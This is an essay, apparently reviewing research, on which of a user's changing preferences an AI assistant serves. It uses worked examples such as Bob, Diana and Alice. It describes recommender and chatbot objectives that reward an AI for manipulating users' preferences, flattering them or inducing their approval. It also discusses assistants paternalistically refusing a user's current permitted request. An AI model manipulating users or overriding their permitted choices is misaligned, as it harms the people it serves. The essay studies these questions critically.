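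Developers already use rough versions of some of these objectives. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period resembles maximising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles maximising final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can infer a user's preference state from the information it has.

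The paper concludes that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Another of its examples helps explain why. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her four rewards are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the rewards and the way preferences change must treat the two alike. It can't get Diana to exercise without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

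The cautious objectives do not always lead to inaction. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which is not quite right. Inaction passes the first part of the test because it is never worse than itself, but it fails the second part whenever another policy is better for one version of the user and worse for none. The more serious problem is that people who change their minds about something important often disagree with their earlier selves.

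Constructed examples like these show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also don't rule out a better ninth objective, though the comparison of Bob and Diana suggests that such an objective would need information beyond the rewards, such as how the preferences changed.

### What discounting old feedback chooses

Developers who discount old feedback also choose which preferences to serve, perhaps without intending to. The system estimates the user's current preferences and then typically plans as if they will last. This amounts to using the initial-reward objective but treating the latest preferences as the initial ones at every step.

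Carroll and colleagues work out what such a system would do. It leaves Bob alone while he has his original views but feeds him conspiracy theories if something else makes him a believer. It pushes Derek into poetry and stops once he hates it. It nudges Diana only when she is already energised. Restarting therefore stops the system from acting on an old preference once the user changes, but it makes the system act entirely on their current preference, even if that preference was induced.

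The discount factor γ determines how long Alice's earlier choices count. With γ = 0.9, the system would mostly serve her current preferences after about seven fast-food orders, and with γ = 0.95, after 14. Developers usually choose γ to predict behaviour well, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to serve her earlier or current preferences.

Her original request, "Refuse my later requests", is also an instruction about how to treat future evidence, so the assistant should not give it less weight over time, as it would with old evidence that she enjoys salad.

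Weighting a user's earlier and later preferences equally isn't neutral either, because the resulting mixture may match nothing the person has ever wanted. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests reweighting feedback when a change is legitimate and using noise-tolerant methods when answers vary at random. A developer who follows this advice must first decide which changes are legitimate.

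### Whether a later self can compensate an earlier one

Real-time reward lets the conspiracy theorist's later enjoyment make up for the original Bob's objection. This seems reasonable if a later gain in a life cancels an earlier loss, a view Parfit challenged. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the self-interest theory, which holds that a rational person makes their whole life go as well as possible. On this theory, the difference between two people is supremely important but the difference between one person at two times is unimportant, and Parfit argues that this contrast is indefensible. In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) adds that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people. If so, 800 points for the conspiracy theorist do not simply outweigh what the original Bob wanted.

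The main rival is the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims. *Parfit's P* reports that Parfit preferred a critical version, which allows that some aims are irrational. An assistant that discounts old feedback roughly applies the uncritical version to its user. But Parfit was asking what it is rational for a person to do, and an assistant acting for someone else may need a different rule.

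Some followers of Kant reply that people have practical reasons to think of their lives as a whole when they deliberate, whatever the truth about personal identity. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that such replies fail. Even if they succeed, they give Alice a reason to make one plan for her life but don't determine which of her two plans her assistant should follow.

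The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise, choosing by a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. In Bob's case, the result depends heavily on the weights. Per step, the original Bob assigns 10 to a life without conspiracy theories and −100 to a life full of them, while the conspiracy theorist assigns −100 and 100. With equal weights, the averages are −45 and 0, which favours influencing Bob. To prevent that, the original Bob needs more than about 65% of the weight. But giving the tired Diana the same weight would leave her on the couch, so the weights have to come from a judgement about which self deserves more say. Carroll and colleagues also warn that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

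### Changes that would have happened anyway

A system could decide based on whether the change in preference is the user's own, rather than by weighing the user's earlier self against the later one. If the change is the user's own, the system would follow the new preference. Otherwise, it would give more authority to the old one.

One test is whether the user's preferences would have changed without the system. It works best in Bob's case, because he would have kept his original views if the system had left him alone. Under this test, the system has no reason to create preferences that are easy to satisfy, because it would gain no authority from them.

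*Constructive Alignment* applies the same idea by limiting influence relative to a reference policy. Its formula compares only the expected preference states under the two policies, so it can miss large effects. Suppose a user likes cooking and travel videos equally, and a policy has an even chance of raising cooking's share of their preference to 90% or lowering it to 10%. The expected share is still 50%, so the measured influence is zero, even though the policy is certain to change the user's preferences a great deal.

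The test also rejects changes that people seek out, like those of the person who joins a music service to learn about jazz. Yet it accepts a gambling addiction that develops without the assistant's help, although the gambler may want to be rid of it. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The test therefore shows whether the system is responsible for a change, but not whether the change is good for the user or truly theirs.

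### Changes that come from information and reasoning

Suppose Alice's doctor tells her that her health problem is gone and that an occasional burger will do no harm. She reconsiders and asks the assistant to order one. She still wants to stay healthy, and her earlier self would probably have agreed if she had known what the doctor said. The assistant can therefore place the order without choosing between her earlier and later preferences.

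*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes such cases from fundamental changes, which don't come from new information about something the person already wants. A test based on information and reasoning handles the doctor's news well, but an assistant could exploit the test by showing Alice only the studies that make fast food look harmless. Each study might be real and her reasoning sound, yet the assistant would have chosen her conclusion in advance. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should not increase the expected error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This rule would forbid the biased selection if it misled her, but enforcing it requires an independent way of knowing what is true.

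The test also excludes many important changes that nobody would call manipulation. People come to love jazz by listening to it rather than by weighing arguments for it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their core preferences. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul argues that people who don't know what it is like to be a parent cannot rationally decide to become one based on what they think it would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as another example.

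If Paul is right, more information beforehand cannot fully settle such choices, because the missing knowledge comes only with the experience. Even someone who foresees how their preferences will change must decide which ones to act on. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should depend only on the preferences the person has before the change. An assistant that gave weight only to reasoned changes would implicitly answer yes, and would treat a new parent's priorities as suspect.

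### Changes the user endorses on reflection

The user's own judgment seems a better guide to changes like these. Suppose that after a month of nudges, Diana understands how the trainer works, is glad that it got her exercising, and would choose it again. Her endorsement is a good reason to accept the change, even though the trainer caused it and she didn't reason her way to it.

But a system can also induce endorsement. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of the content that converted him, and Alice is satisfied after the assistant has soothed her worries. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how dissatisfied a person may be when they look back from their final preferences. Alone, this limit has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the system can meet it by changing the preferences the person judges by. The paper therefore combines it with limits on influence and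 on false beliefs.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein held that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew replied that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to policies with many steps.

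Asking at both times protects Bob, whose original self objects. It can still allow Diana's trainer, even though she objects while she is tired, because Pettigrew counts a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times. Diana may not want a nudge this minute but still agree, if asked for her overall judgement, that the trainer should send it. The trainer should therefore explain what it will do and get her permission before it starts.

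Earlier approval is not always reliable either. If an assistant has shaped someone's views for years, it may have partly shaped the opinion they held before the latest change. And before a transformative experience, a person may object to a future they cannot yet properly imagine. Requiring approval both before and after a change is still the strongest of these tests, because a system cannot pass it just by changing the user's mind afterwards. The test is better suited to granting permission than to refusing it. A change that fails the test may still be good, but the system should not try to cause it.

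### Requests that bind a later self

Alice's original request is a commitment device, a way of making herself keep to a plan. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, which change a person's incentives, from hard ones, which remove options. An assistant that reminds Alice of her plan or makes her wait is a soft device. One that refuses outright is a hard device only if Alice can't order from another app. If she can, the refusal only delays her by a few minutes.

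The classic case for refusal is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that if something in a person's surroundings will predictably capture their later self, refusing the later self's request protects the person's agency. Odysseus knew what would tempt him, roughly how long it would last, and that he would want his freedom back afterwards. But Alice's request covers any unhealthy food and has no end date. Her later order could come from a craving, but it could also follow good news from her doctor.

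A request to be bound is easier to honour if it states what it covers, when it ends and how to cancel it. Alice could say that any cancellation takes effect the next morning. This would stop her from acting on most cravings, but would delay a considered change of mind by only a day. She would also have agreed to the delay in advance, so the assistant would not have to guess which of her conflicting preferences is the real one.

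### The case for obeying the current user

Without such terms, there are good reasons to do what the user now asks. Adults are normally free to change their minds, and people can usually release themselves from promises they made only to themselves. The current request is also the assistant's clearest evidence of what the user wants. If the assistant overrides it, it is relying on its own guess about why Alice changed her mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns against assistants that paternalistically make decisions at odds with how users understand their own interests. Claiming to serve a user's "true" preferences also makes it easier for a company to serve its own interests.

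The strongest objection to following Alice's present preference is that a later Alice will live with the health effects and can't yet say what she wants. This is a reason for caution when an action is dangerous or hard to reverse, but it hardly justifies refusing one meal. If it did, an assistant could overrule almost anything a user enjoys.

Obeying the current user also differs from maximising their satisfaction over time. An assistant that aims for high future satisfaction has a reason to change what Alice will ask for, whereas one that carries out today's request does not gain from changing tomorrow's. The obedient assistant may still change her preferences by accident, and it would then fully obey the changed ones. Developers therefore need to measure and limit the assistant's influence on users' preferences, as well as decide whose requests to follow.

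The assistant can warn the user instead of refusing or simply obeying. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes that when people want to share sensitive brain data, the system should explain the risks, suggest less invasive options, and go ahead if the user shows that they understand. The assistant could remind Alice once that she had asked it to refuse such orders because of her health, and ask whether she wants to drop that rule or make an exception. If she still wants the food, it should order it.
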